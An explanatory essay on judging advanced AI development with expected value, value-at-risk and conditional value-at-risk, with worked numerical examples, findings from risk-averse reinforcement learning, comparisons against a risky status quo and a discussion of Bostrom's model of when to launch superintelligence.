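# Weighing the benefits of advanced AI against its worst outcomes: tail measures and mean-risk objectives

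## Expected value, conditional value-at-risk and a worked AI example

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) measures the risk of a decision as the average outcome over its worst cases, such as the worst 5% of possible outcomes. Banks and funds use it to estimate their losses when things go badly. Royset (2022), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, traces the spread of such measures from finance into engineering design, defence planning and machine learning. A mean-risk objective combines a measure of risk with the expected outcome, so good cases count as well as bad ones.

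The difference matters for advanced AI because the fears and the hopes concern different parts of the same distribution of outcomes. People fear the cases in which they lose control of the technology or someone does enormous harm with it, and hope for the rest, in which it brings better medicine, faster science and greater wealth. A criterion that averages only the worst cases gives full weight to the harms but may leave out the benefits entirely.

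### One path, two outcomes

Suppose a society can choose whether to develop AI. If it does, the result is a catastrophe worth −100 with probability p, and otherwise a success worth +50. Declining to develop AI is worth 0 for certain. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of how good or bad AI will be.

The numbers are in units of value, which measure everything the decision-maker cares about, including lives, freedom and the survival of the species, on a single scale where higher is better. Zero is the baseline, the outcome with which the decision-maker compares AI development. The size of the unit is arbitrary, because multiplying every figure by a thousand would leave every comparison unchanged. But the ratio between the figures matters. Catastrophe here is twice as bad as success is good, and someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times worse than that would need different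 figures and might reach different verdicts.

The example also takes the probability p as given, using two values, 10% and 2%. *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952), the paper in which mean-risk analysis began, similarly divides an investor's problem into forming beliefs about how securities will perform and choosing a portfolio given those beliefs, and deals only with the second part.

### Expected value

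The expected value of a decision, also called its mean, is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the path with a 10% chance of catastrophe:

0.10 × (−100) + 0.90 × 50 = −10 + 45 = +35

With a 2% chance the same sum gives −2 + 49 = +47. Both results are above 0, so someone who maximises expected value develops AI in either case.

In this sum, good outcomes can offset bad ones without limit. At p = 10%, the catastrophe contributes −10 and success contributes +45, more than four times as much. Royset considers this reasonable when people repeat a decision many times, care about average performance and trust their probabilities. He considers it less reasonable for things that happen once or a few times, such as earthquakes, a Mars landing and certain military missions. The development of advanced AI looks more like the Mars landing. If it ends in extinction,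 there are no later attempts to offset the loss.

Markowitz objected to maximising expected return for a different reason. An investor who does so puts everything into the security with the highest expected return and never has a reason to prefer a diversified portfolio to all undiversified ones, yet investors do diversify, and sensibly. He therefore proposed that they treat expected return as desirable and variance (the average squared deviation from the expected value) as undesirable, and choose among the portfolios with the least variance for a given expected return or more.

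Variance is an awkward measure for a problem like AI because it grows with good surprises as well as bad ones. At p = 10%, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the example path is 45. Raising the value of success from +50 to +100 increases it to 60, so the path counts as riskier even though the catastrophe is no more likely and no worse. Many decision-makers, as Royset points out, worry more about variability on the bad side of the mean than on the good side, and a tail measure depends only on the bad side.

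### From value-at-risk to CVaR

The older tail measure, value-at-risk (VaR), is a quantile. It is the lowest outcome z for which the probability of getting z or worse is at least α. The tail level α is the chosen share of the probability that counts as the tail, and it is 5% unless stated otherwise.

At p = 10%, the VaR of the example path is −100. At p = 2%, it is +50, the same as if success were certain, because VaR is the outcome at the 5% mark and the catastrophe takes up only the worst 2% of the probability. The VaR would still be +50 if the catastrophe were worth −1,000,000.

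Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, object that VaR gives the smallest loss to expect within the worst cases but doesn't measure how serious the losses beyond that threshold are. They argue that it is more natural to ask for the expected loss in those cases. CVaR provides this by averaging the outcomes over the worst fraction α of the probability.

At p = 10% the worst 5% consists entirely of catastrophe, so CVaR is −100. At p = 2% it holds two percentage points of catastrophe and three of success:

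(2 × (−100) + 3 × 50) / 5 = (−200 + 150) / 5 = −10

That calculation splits the success outcome, which has a probability of 98%, and puts three percentage points of it in the tail. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, call this splitting a probability atom. They warn that, contrary to popular belief, CVaR is not in general the average of the outcomes beyond VaR. In this example, CVaR is −10, because it weights the −100 outcome at 40% and the +50 outcome at 60%. Averaging every outcome no better than the VaR of +50 would instead include the whole distribution and give the mean, +47. Averaging only the outcomes strictly worse than +50 would give −100.

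A formula produces the right figure without any explicit splitting. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived it for losses. In the version for gains, which Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, use, Z is the uncertain outcome, E the expected value and k a trial threshold:

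CVaR = the maximum over k of { k − (1/α) × E[max(k − Z, 0)] }

The term max(k − Z, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the outcome falls below the threshold. It is zero whenever the outcome reaches k. The formula takes the average shortfall, multiplies it by 1/α, which is 20 at a tail level of 5%, and subtracts the result from k. A higher threshold adds to the first term and also increases the shortfall, and the best compromise lies at the VaR. At p = 2%:

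- k = 0 gives 0 − 20 × (0.02 × 100) = −40
- k = 50 gives 50 − 20 × (0.02 × 150) = −10
- k = 51 gives 51 − 20 × (0.02 × 151 + 0.98 × 1) = −29

The maximum is −10, as before. Rockafellar and Uryasev were drawn to this approach because an analyst can compute CVaR without finding VaR first, and can often choose the best portfolio by linear programming, a standard and fast method. Their 1999 paper assumed distributions without jumps, which rules out an example with only two outcomes, but their later paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers discrete cases.

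Readers who look up these measures will find the signs and levels reversed. Rockafellar and Uryasev measure losses, so higher values are worse, and they give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the usual levels. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that the CVaR of gains at 5% is the CVaR of losses at 95% with the sign changed. A CVaR of −10 here would appear in a finance text as a loss of 10 at the 95% level. CVaR is also called expected shortfall, average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk and superquantile.

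Rockafellar and Uryasev coined the term "conditional value-at-risk", though they acknowledged similar ideas in earlier work on stochastic programming. Acerbi and Tasche arrived at the measure while looking for a replacement for VaR, which fails one of the axioms for a sensible measure of risk that Artzner and colleagues had set out in 1997. That axiom requires that the risk of two portfolios held together never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

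### Why a tail measure appeals when the bad case is a catastrophe

CVaR depends on both how likely the catastrophe is and how bad it is. If p = 2% and the catastrophe is worth −1,000 instead of −100, VaR stays at +50, but CVaR falls from −10 to −370.

Royset gives a less extreme case, using costs instead of gains. Two decisions have the same expected cost and the same standard deviation, but the first can cost as much as 1, while the second never costs more than 1/3. The first has a slightly lower 80% quantile (0.106 against 0.122) but a higher average cost over the worst 20% of outcomes (0.404 against 0.230). For someone who wants to avoid the very bad result, the average is surely the better guide.

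CVaR is also less extreme than judging a decision by its worst possible outcome. Under a worst-case rule, the example path is worth −100 at any p above zero, so a one-in-a-billion risk counts as much as an even chance. CVaR equals the mean when the tail level α is 100%, and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards zero. The choice of α can therefore affect whether the path is judged worthwhile. At p = 2%, the path has a CVaR of −10 when α is 5% and +20 when α is 10%.

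*Planning for Risk-Aversion and Expected Value in MDPs* (Rigter, Duckworth and colleagues, 2022) explains that CVaR also equals the expected value under the most pessimistic probabilities possible if no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as it was. At a tail level (α) of 5%, that factor is 20. A 2% chance of catastrophe becomes 40%, and CVaR is again 0.40 × (−100) + 0.60 × 50 = −10. A 10% chance would become 200%, so it is capped at 100%, and CVaR is −100.

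Read this way, CVaR suits someone who suspects that the official probability of disaster is too low. Royset lists doubts about the model as one reason to be risk-averse. But the multiplication also enlarges any error in that probability. If the true probability is 3% rather than 2%, the mean drops from +47 to +45.5, while CVaR drops from −10 to −40. Sarykalin and colleagues caution that CVaR may perform relatively poorly on new data when the analyst has modelled the tail badly. This is a difficulty for AI because there is no record of past catastrophes from which to estimate p, and nobody can judge p to anywhere near one percentage point.

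Protecting against the worst outcomes sacrifices much more expected value in some cases than in others. Luo and colleagues use a maze in which the shortest route to the goal crosses a square with a highly variable reward. A program that maximises expected return takes the short route, while one that maximises CVaR at a small tail level takes a longer route and gives up only a little expected return. In the AI example, the safe choice is not to develop the technology at all, which lowers expected value by 35 or 47 units.

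### Two rules, opposite answers

The illustrative figures for the two paths and the alternative are these:

| | Path with p = 10% | Path with p = 2% | Not developing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | +35 | +47 | 0 |
| VaR at 5% | −100 | +50 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | −100 | −10 | 0 |

A tail-only rule accepts or ranks options by a tail measure alone. Someone who applies such a rule with CVaR compares −100 and −10 with the certain 0 and refuses both paths, while someone who goes by expected value accepts both. They agree on the probability and value of every outcome, so more evidence about AI would not by itself resolve their disagreement.

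The two cases don't establish whether a tail-only rule forbids all AI development that carries some risk of catastrophe. If it did, it would amount to a ban, and estimating p would be pointless. The second case gives a reason to doubt that the rule is so strict. At p = 2%, some of the success already falls within the worst 5% of outcomes and raises their average from −100 to −10. A smaller p would raise it further, perhaps above zero. Whether the rule always forbids development therefore depends on where the average crosses zero.

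The other open question is how much the +50 should count. At p = 10%, it has no effect under the tail-only rule. If success were worth +5,000 instead, the expected value would rise to +4,490, but CVaR would still be −100. Luo and colleagues run into a practical version of this problem when they train programs to maximise CVaR, because the standard method discards every trial run outside the worst fraction α, which is 95% of them when α is 5%. Rigter and colleagues also warn that optimising CVaR alone may give poor results on average. Expected value counts the +50 in full, weighted by its 90% probability. A mean-risk objective, such as a weighted average of the mean and CVaR, falls in between, but someone has to choose the weight and justify it.

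## How much of the benefit a tail-only rule counts

The common claim that CVaR ignores the upside (the value of outcomes better than the baseline) is true in the running example only when the probability of catastrophe is 5% or more. Catastrophe then fills the whole tail, as it does at 10%. At 2%, some of the success falls inside the tail and has 60% of the weight in CVaR, compared with 98% in the expected value.

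### Cutoff probabilities

The cutoff probability of a criterion is the highest p at which it still accepts a path. It depends on the ratio of benefit to loss. Call this ratio b, so that a catastrophe is worth −L and a success +bL. In the example, L is 100 and b is 0.5. The baseline is 0 with certainty, although in reality a world without advanced AI has risks of its own.

The expected value is −pL + (1 − p)bL. It is 0 or higher as long as

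p ≤ b / (1 + b)

For p below α, CVaR is [−pL + (α − p)bL] / α, because success fills only the part of the tail that catastrophe leaves free. It is 0 or higher as long as

p ≤ α × b / (1 + b)

In the example, the expected-value cutoff is 33.3% and the CVaR cutoff is 1.67%. The CVaR cutoff is always α times the expected-value cutoff, so at a tail level of 5% it is one twentieth as large. This fits the reading of CVaR as an expected value under pessimistic probabilities, since multiplying 1.67% by 20 gives 33.3%, where an expected-value maximiser would also stop.

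A tail-only rule that uses CVaR is therefore much stricter than expected value, but it isn't a ban. At p = 1%, the example path has a CVaR of +20 and passes. A larger benefit also raises the cutoff. At p = 2%, increasing the value of success from +50 to +70 lifts CVaR from −10 to +2, so the path passes.

That help is limited because b / (1 + b) approaches 1 as b grows, and the CVaR cutoff therefore approaches 5% but never reaches it. The table gives the smallest value of success at which each criterion accepts a path whose catastrophe is worth −100. All the figures are illustrative arithmetic.

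| Chance of catastrophe | Weight of success in CVaR | Success needed under expected value | Success needed under CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | +1.0 | +25 |
| 2% | 60% | +2.0 | +67 |
| 4% | 20% | +4.2 | +400 |
| 4.9% | 2% | +5.2 | +4,900 |
| 5% | 0% | +5.3 | no value is enough |
| 10% | 0% | +11.1 | no value is enough |

The last rows are hard to defend. Nobody can distinguish a 4.9% chance of catastrophe from a 5% chance, yet under the rule a large enough benefit justifies the path at 4.9% and no benefit justifies it at 5%. The only reason to say that benefits can no longer outweigh harms at that point is that somebody chose 5% as the tail level.

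At the other extreme, someone might think extinction is 1,000 times as bad as success is good. Then b is 0.001, and the cutoffs fall to about one in 1,000 under expected value and one in 20,000 under CVaR. The two cutoffs still differ by a factor of 20, but the change in the benefit-to-loss ratio has moved both of them by much more than that.

### Which gains enter the tail

The example allows only one kind of success. Suppose instead that success comes in two sizes, +10 and +90, each with a probability of 49%, and that catastrophe keeps its 2%. The expected value is still +47. CVaR falls from −10 to −34, because the three percentage points of success in the tail now come entirely from the smaller kind:

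(2 × (−100) + 3 × 10) / 5 = −34

Doubling the larger success to +180 raises the expected value to +91.1 but leaves CVaR at −34. Even when CVaR includes some of the upside, it includes only the smaller gains.

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, use this fact to train programs. They prove that a program can find the policy with the best CVaR by maximising an ordinary average, provided that it first reduces every result above a certain cap to the cap itself. The right cap is the VaR of the best policy. The threshold formula for CVaR leads to the same conclusion. With k set at the VaR, it rearranges to

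CVaR = { E[min(Z, k)] − (1 − α) × k } / α

where min(Z, k) is the outcome after capping. In the case with two sizes of success the VaR is +10, and a success worth +90 therefore counts as +10.

The possibility of a harmless disappointment has a larger effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI turns out to be worth exactly 0, the same as never developing it, a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and an 89.9% chance of success at +50. The expected value is +44.85, but the worst 5% of outcomes now consists of 0.1 percentage points of catastrophe and 4.9 of disappointment, so CVaR is −2. The tail-only rule therefore rejects the path, and would do so for any chance of catastrophe above zero, however valuable success would be.

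The cutoff of 1.67% thus depends on success being almost certain once catastrophe has been avoided. If there is also a probability q of disappointment, meaning a worthless but harmless result, the cutoff becomes (α − q) × b / (1 + b). In the example, it falls to 0.67% when q is 3% and to zero when q reaches 5%. CVaR therefore ignores the upside whenever catastrophe and disappointment together fill the tail, not only when catastrophe fills it alone. A 5% chance of disappointment doesn't seem much to assume for a technology as uncertain as advanced AI, and with it the rule bans every path that carries any risk of catastrophe.

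### Measures that leave gains out by design

A harm-only tail measure sets every gain to zero before averaging the tail. In the example, it gives −40 at p = 2%, −2 at p = 0.1% and −0.002 at p = one in a million. The −2 matches the result in the case with a likely disappointment because zeros fill the rest of the tail in both calculations.

Whether such a measure forbids all risky development depends on its tolerance. A decision-maker who insists on a result of at least 0 rejects every path with any chance of catastrophe, whatever the tail level. One who accepts a result as low as −20 allows a chance of catastrophe of up to 1%. The size of the benefit doesn't matter in either case.

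In finance, this disregard of gains is called surplus invariance. Koch-Medina, Moreno-Bromberg and Munari (2014), in *Capital adequacy tests and limited liability of financial institutions*, study the tests that regulators use to decide whether a bank or insurer has enough capital. An institution's surplus is the excess of its assets over its liabilities, and a test is surplus invariant if two institutions with identical losses in every circumstance always get the same result, whatever their gains. They argue that regulators should want this property because creditors suffer from a default and get nothing from a surplus. *Diversification, protection of liability holders and regulatory arbitrage* (2015) shows that such a test is fully determined by the losses it accepts.

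CVaR lacks the property. At p = 2%, the path with a success of +50 fails and the path with +70 passes, though both have the same catastrophe at the same probability. A VaR test has the property, because it depends only on whether the probability of a loss exceeds α. He and Peng (2017) note in *Surplus-Invariant, Law-Invariant, and Conic Acceptance Sets* that the Basel II banking rules use VaR to test capital, while Basel III prescribes CVaR at the 97.5% level for market risk. Under the CVaR test, gains can in principle help a bank pass.

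Surplus invariance becomes restrictive when combined with certain other requirements, such as coherence, which here means that rescaling acceptable positions or adding them together always gives another acceptable position. Koch-Medina and colleagues prove that, under a technical continuity condition, the only coherent tests that ignore gains are scenario tests. In a scenario test, the regulator chooses a set of scenarios and forbids any loss in them, but allows losses of any size in all others. Exchanges use such tests, and *Surplus-invariant risk measures* (2017) describes one that the Chicago Mercantile Exchange developed to calculate the deposits it requires from traders.

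If the verdict must also depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes (law invariance), the regulator can't pick out particular scenarios, and the one remaining test accepts a position only if its chance of a loss is zero. This is the harm-only measure with zero tolerance. Koch-Medina and colleagues consider it too restrictive for banks, since only an institution that could never default would pass.

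He and Peng drop the requirement that the sum of acceptable positions also be acceptable. They keep surplus invariance, law invariance and conicity, which requires that multiplying every outcome by the same positive number not change whether a position is acceptable. With one more technical condition, they show that the only remaining tests are essentially VaR tests. In the AI example, such a test only limits p, however bad the catastrophe is.

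Someone who wants to ignore benefits, permit some risk and still account for severity has to give up conicity. He and Peng mention one test that does this, the shortfall-risk test, which weights the harm by an increasing function and limits the expected result. The simplest version leaves the harm unweighted and caps its expected size at a fixed number, say 1 unit. A catastrophe worth −100 may then have a probability of up to 1%, and one worth −1,000 up to 0.1%. The risk measures behind this test have excess invariance, a property that He and Peng attribute to Staum (2013), which means that two positions with the same losses always have the same measured risk.

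Giving up conicity seems to matter little for catastrophes. A bank may reasonably object if doubling in size makes an acceptable balance sheet unacceptable, but it is hard to see why a catastrophe ten times as bad should be allowed the same probability. The rule is still open to the objection that it disregards benefits. With the limit of 1 unit, a path with a 1.1% chance of catastrophe fails even if success would end all disease.

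### Ties above the tail level

CVaR's second defect is that it does not reflect increases in the probability of catastrophe, p, once p exceeds α, because the tail then contains only catastrophe. In the example, a path with a 10% chance of catastrophe and one with a 90% chance both have a CVaR of −100, although their expected values are +35 and −85.

If society can also decline to develop AI, the tie does no damage, because a decision-maker who follows the tail-only rule rejects both paths. The tie matters when every available path has a risk above 5%, or when someone has to decide whether safety work is worth doing. Work that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 10% leaves CVaR at −100. If the work also lowers the payoff by one unit in every outcome, CVaR falls to −101, and a decision-maker who follows the rule prefers the path with a 90% chance of catastrophe. The expected value of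 the safer path, including that loss, is +34. Cutting the risk from 5% to 2% raises CVaR from −100 to −10. The rule counts only reductions in risk below the tail level, so it is of no use to people who believe that the risk is well above that level.

The obvious remedy is to break ties with the mean. Rigter and colleagues built a planning algorithm that first secures the best possible CVaR and then looks for the best expected result among the policies that achieve it. In their tasks, ties arise when a program has done so well partway through a run that it can keep its final result out of the worst 2%. From then on, every policy that is certain to keep it out gives the same CVaR, so the algorithm chooses among them to improve the average. The leading earlier algorithm, which Chow and colleagues published in 2015, continues to plan for the worst case even then.

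Rigter and colleagues tested the algorithms on four tasks, with 20,000 runs of each. In one, a shop decides how much stock to buy at each of ten stages as demand rises and falls. In another, a car crosses Los Angeles, with travel times partly drawn from real traffic sensors. A third is a betting game in which the player starts with 5 units of money. The results below are for a tail level of 2%. The shop's profits and the player's money are converted from the costs reported in the paper.

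| | CVaR only | CVaR first, then the mean | Mean only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop: average profit | 114 | 150 | 164 |
| Shop: profit in worst 2% of runs | 14 | 13 | −16 |
| Car: average minutes | 167 | 164 | 120 |
| Car: minutes in worst 2% of runs | 210 | 211 | 316 |
| Betting: average money at the end | 5 | 5 | 42 |
| Betting: money in worst 2% of runs | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In the shop, breaking ties recovers 36 of the 51 units of average profit that the CVaR-only algorithm loses, and the tail stays the same to within sampling error. For the car, it recovers only 3 of the 47 minutes lost. In the betting game, it recovers nothing because the policy with the best CVaR is never to bet, even though each unit staked earns 0.95 units on average. With a wider tail of 20%, the player does bet, and breaking ties raises the average final amount of money from 17 to 24.

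Tie-breaking thus avoids waste when options have the same tail measure, but it can't override a difference in that measure. In the AI example, it would rank the 10% path above the 90% path if their CVaRs were exactly equal. If the safer path were one unit worse in every outcome, there would be no tie to break, and the algorithm would choose the 90% path again.

### Training programs on their worst results

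In the planning tasks the program knew the probabilities. Other programs have to learn by trial and error, and the standard method for training them on CVaR uses only the worst fraction α of their trial runs. Greenberg and colleagues (2022) found in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* that this can prevent a program from ever learning what success looks like, which they call "blindness to success".

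The main test was a maze in which an agent earns 16 points for reaching the goal and loses one point per step, up to 32. The short route crosses a zone where, 20% of the time, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The expected loss to the guard is therefore only 6.4 points, and the short route has the best average result. The long route avoids the guard and has the best CVaR at 5%.

The standard method learned neither route. Each training step used 400 runs, and only the worst 20 (5%) guided the learning. At first about 70% of the runs reached the goal by the short route and 10% by the long one. The program soon learned to avoid the guard, and the share of runs on the long route rose to as much as 50%. But none of those runs was ever among the worst 20, so the program never learned to prefer the long route. After about ten steps, in nearly all of the worst runs the program went nowhere and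 scored −32. Because those scores were identical, the method could not tell how to improve, and learning stopped.

Greenberg and colleagues also proved how hard it is to escape such a state. Suppose that the worst share β of a program's results are all equal and that β is larger than α. With N runs per step, the probability of escaping within n steps is at most

n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

For β = 25%, α = 5%, N = 400 and a million steps, this is less than one in ten million.

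Their solution was to begin training with all the runs, narrow gradually to the worst 5%, and meanwhile generate difficult conditions more often than they naturally occur. Neither change was enough by itself. A program trained with only the gradual narrowing encountered the long route but settled on the short one. With both changes, it learned the long route. In a second task, in which a car follows an erratic driver, the standard method had a worse CVaR than a method that ignored risk. The combined method reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the alternatives. In a third task, assigning servers to user requests, the combined method had a 17% lower CVaR cost than the standard method and a 33% lower average cost. The standard method always ran eight servers, while the combined method normally ran five and added more when demand surged.

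The training method caused these failures. In the maze, the policy with the best CVaR does reach the goal, but the standard method failed to find it. Later work has fixed much of this problem. Mead and colleagues keep every run and cap the high scores, as described above, so the program still learns from successful runs. They trained six programs with each method in a harder version of the maze, where the penalty per step no longer stopped at 32. With capping, all six learned the best route for CVaR. With a stronger version of the standard method, two learned it, one took the short route and three never reached the goal. No program trained with the original method reached the goal.

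The correct cap is hard to set because it depends on the best policy, which nobody knows at the start, so the method has to estimate the cap during training. In the mazes, programs did worse when the minimum cap started at the theoretically correct value than when it started lower, because they settled on the short route before discovering the long one. In a simulated Moon landing, a cap based on a cautious policy didn't reliably lead to the best result, and to find a suitable cap, Mead and colleagues first had to train a program that ignored risk.

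These results are limited evidence about AI policy. Mead and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which the best policy for CVaR differs greatly from the best policy for the mean, so their results can't show how often the two diverge elsewhere. The programs could also fail thousands of times and start again under the same probabilities. A society deciding whether to develop advanced AI has neither repeated attempts nor fixed probabilities, and no government learns by repeatedly adjusting to the worst 5% of its past outcomes. The tasks do show that a policy can sacrifice average results without gaining any protection in the tail, and that a learner who studies only failures may end up doing nothing even when a safe and productive option exists. The experiments don't test whether the second result applies to regulators who study accidents and never the projects that went well, so that comparison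 is only an analogy.

The evidence for a related claim about prediction is weaker than it first appears. A forecasting system is calibrated if events it gives a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. In *On the Calibration of Conditional-Value-at-Risk*, Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) derive a formula and conclude from it that training on CVaR improves calibration for the cases with the largest errors at the expense of the rest. They suggest that CVaR may therefore be a poor choice for general-purpose language models, though useful for adapting them to particular safety-critical tasks.

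However, Verma and colleagues' one simulation doesn't show the loss. It used 5,000 invented patients, 20% of whom had a disease. Compared with ordinary training, CVaR training reduced the calibration error from 21.08% to 7.53% among the sick and from 6.44% to 3.67% among all patients. They give no separate figure for the cases outside the tail. In their notation, the setting of 0.30 also makes the tail the worst 70% of errors, which leaves few ordinary cases outside it. The derivation seems to support a milder conclusion than theirs. CVaR doesn't depend on how small the errors outside the tail are, so training rewards neither keeping them small nor enlarging them.

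Some recent work avoids the problem by keeping the average in the objective. In *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, Liang and Yu (2026) measure how far an image falls short of what the user wants, and steer image generators towards a low weighted sum of the average shortfall and its CVaR. They report better results in the tail than methods that consider only the average, with a competitive average shortfall.

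## Comparing AI development with a status quo that is also risky

So far we have assumed that the alternative to developing AI has a certain value of 0, and the argument that a tail-only rule must reject AI depends on that certainty. But a world without advanced AI still faces risks from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and dangerous future inventions, so choosing not to develop AI is also risky.

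Suppose that the status quo carries a 4% chance of a catastrophe as bad as the one AI might cause, and is otherwise worth 0. Its CVaR is

(4 × (−100) + 1 × 0) / 5 = −80

An AI path that cuts the total chance of catastrophe from all causes, including AI, to 2% has a CVaR of −10, as before. Under the tail-only rule, this path lost to a safe alternative, but it beats the risky status quo by 70 units.

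The more dangerous the status quo, the more risk the rule allows on the AI path. The figures below are illustrative, with success valued at +50 and either catastrophe at −100.

| Chance of catastrophe without AI | CVaR without AI | Highest total chance accepted with AI, under CVaR | The same, under expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.67% | 33.3% |
| 1% | −20 | 2.33% | 34.0% |
| 2% | −40 | 3.00% | 34.7% |
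| 4% | −80 | 4.33% | 36.0% |

In the last row, the AI path can be slightly more dangerous than the status quo without ranking below it, because the rest of its tail consists of successes worth +50, while the rest of the status quo's tail consists of zeros. At 5%, the status quo scores −100 and the problem of ties returns, so even a path with a 90% chance of catastrophe ranks no lower than the status quo.

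All this assumes that AI removes other dangers. If the AI path added its own 2% risk and left the existing 4% unchanged, the total risk would be 5.9% and the CVaR −100, compared with −80 without AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) that shares human aims could help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons. He also warns that systems just short of that level could spread the means to make such weapons. It is therefore uncertain whether AI would reduce or increase these other dangers, and by how much.

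The CVaR of the status quo also depends on the time horizon. A steady risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 1% over ten years, 4% over 41 years and 9.5% over a century, which gives a CVaR of −20, −80 and −100 respectively.

### Two ways to use a baseline

Besides comparing two CVaRs, another way to account for a risky baseline is to measure how much worse AI might make things than they would otherwise have been. This means subtracting the outcome without AI from the outcome with it in each possible future, then calculating the CVaR of the difference.

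The result depends on whether the two catastrophes would strike in the same futures. With a 4% risk without AI and a 2% risk with it:

- If AI fails only where the world would have failed anyway, the CVaR of the difference is +30.
- If the two catastrophes are independent, it is −8.4.
- If they never coincide, it is −10.

Doing nothing always scores 0 on this test, because the test measures how each option differs from doing nothing. In the second and third cases, the test therefore rejects an AI path that halves the chance of catastrophe. This happens because most of the futures in which AI fails would have gone well without it.

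The right test depends on what the decision-maker is responsible for. A government that wants humanity to survive, whatever the source of danger, should compare the two CVaRs. The CVaR of the difference suits someone who holds people more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. Doctors and engineers often work under a duty of that kind. Such a duty seems harder to defend when everyone's survival is at stake, because those who would die in a preventable catastrophe have as much to lose as those whom AI would kill.

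### When precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised a general objection to one-sided precaution in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, governments should avoid any course that might cause serious harm. But the alternatives may cause serious harm too. For example, a country that gives up nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal. Sunstein argues that, applied consistently, the principle forbids acting, not acting and everything in between. In his view, people think it gives guidance only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

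In the AI example, requiring CVaR to be at least 0 has this effect. It rules out both the AI path (−10) and the status quo (−80), but society must have one or the other.

One reply is to rank the options instead of testing each against a fixed limit. A ranking always leaves at least one option to choose, which here is the AI path. Sunstein's objection therefore defeats a tail-only rule that accepts or rejects options one at a time, but not one that ranks them, though the ranking still ties options whose risks are above the tail level. A looser limit also helps in this case. If the lowest acceptable CVaR is −20, AI passes and the status quo doesn't. But if AI's risk rose to 3%, its CVaR would be −40 and that limit would again forbid every option.

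A defender of precaution can also apply the principle only to added harm, which is the second test above. This avoids paralysis by always permitting the status quo, so the defender has to justify treating the status quo as special. One justification is reversibility, since a society that declines AI this year can change its mind next year, whereas extinction is permanent. But this argument supports waiting more than permanent refusal, and it is weaker if the status quo could also end in extinction.

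Sunstein kept a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, which is that a government should pick the option with the least bad worst case. This principle doesn't help here because both options have a worst case of −100.

### Bostrom's case for taking the risk

In a 2026 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to the risk of human extinction, compares AI development with risky surgery for a heart patient. Without the operation, the patient faces a small risk of death each day, and those risks accumulate. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk but gives the patient many healthy years if it succeeds. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to pull the trigger is safe. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes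 radically, which he argues superintelligence might make possible.

His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

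(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. The cutoff depends heavily on the extra years. If success added only 20 years, so that people lived another 60, the same sum would give a cutoff of 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good.

The choice becomes more realistic when society can also launch later. In the timing model, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 2.5% a year before the launch and at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400 after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at p₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate r as safety research progresses. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before they can benefit. The best delay is

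t = (1/r) × ln[ p₀ × (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

or zero if that figure is negative. These are some of the delays that the formula gives, in years:

| Yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 8.8 |
| 10% | 0.7 | 9.4 |
| 20% | 3.2 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

In the model, the optimal delay is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate, and even then it is mostly under ten years unless the initial risk is very high. If safety improves very slowly, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough.

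Bostrom then relaxes several assumptions. Discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the best delay, because centuries of extra life count for less while an early death is still nearly as bad. With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch would also be much better, discounting can instead shorten the delay, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

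Diminishing returns also make people more cautious. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, so the 1,000th extra year is presumably worth less than the tenth. He uses a standard curve from economics with a risk-aversion parameter of 0.26, a typical estimate from health research, and finds longer delays but a similar overall picture. Applying the same curve to raw years in the simple model would lower the cutoff from 97% to about 93%, and a parameter of 0.5 would lower it to 83%. Diminishing returns of this size call for far less caution than a tail-only rule, which never accepts a chance of catastrophe above 5% against a safe baseline. In Charles Jones's growth models, however, the conclusion is highly sensitive to how quickly returns diminish.

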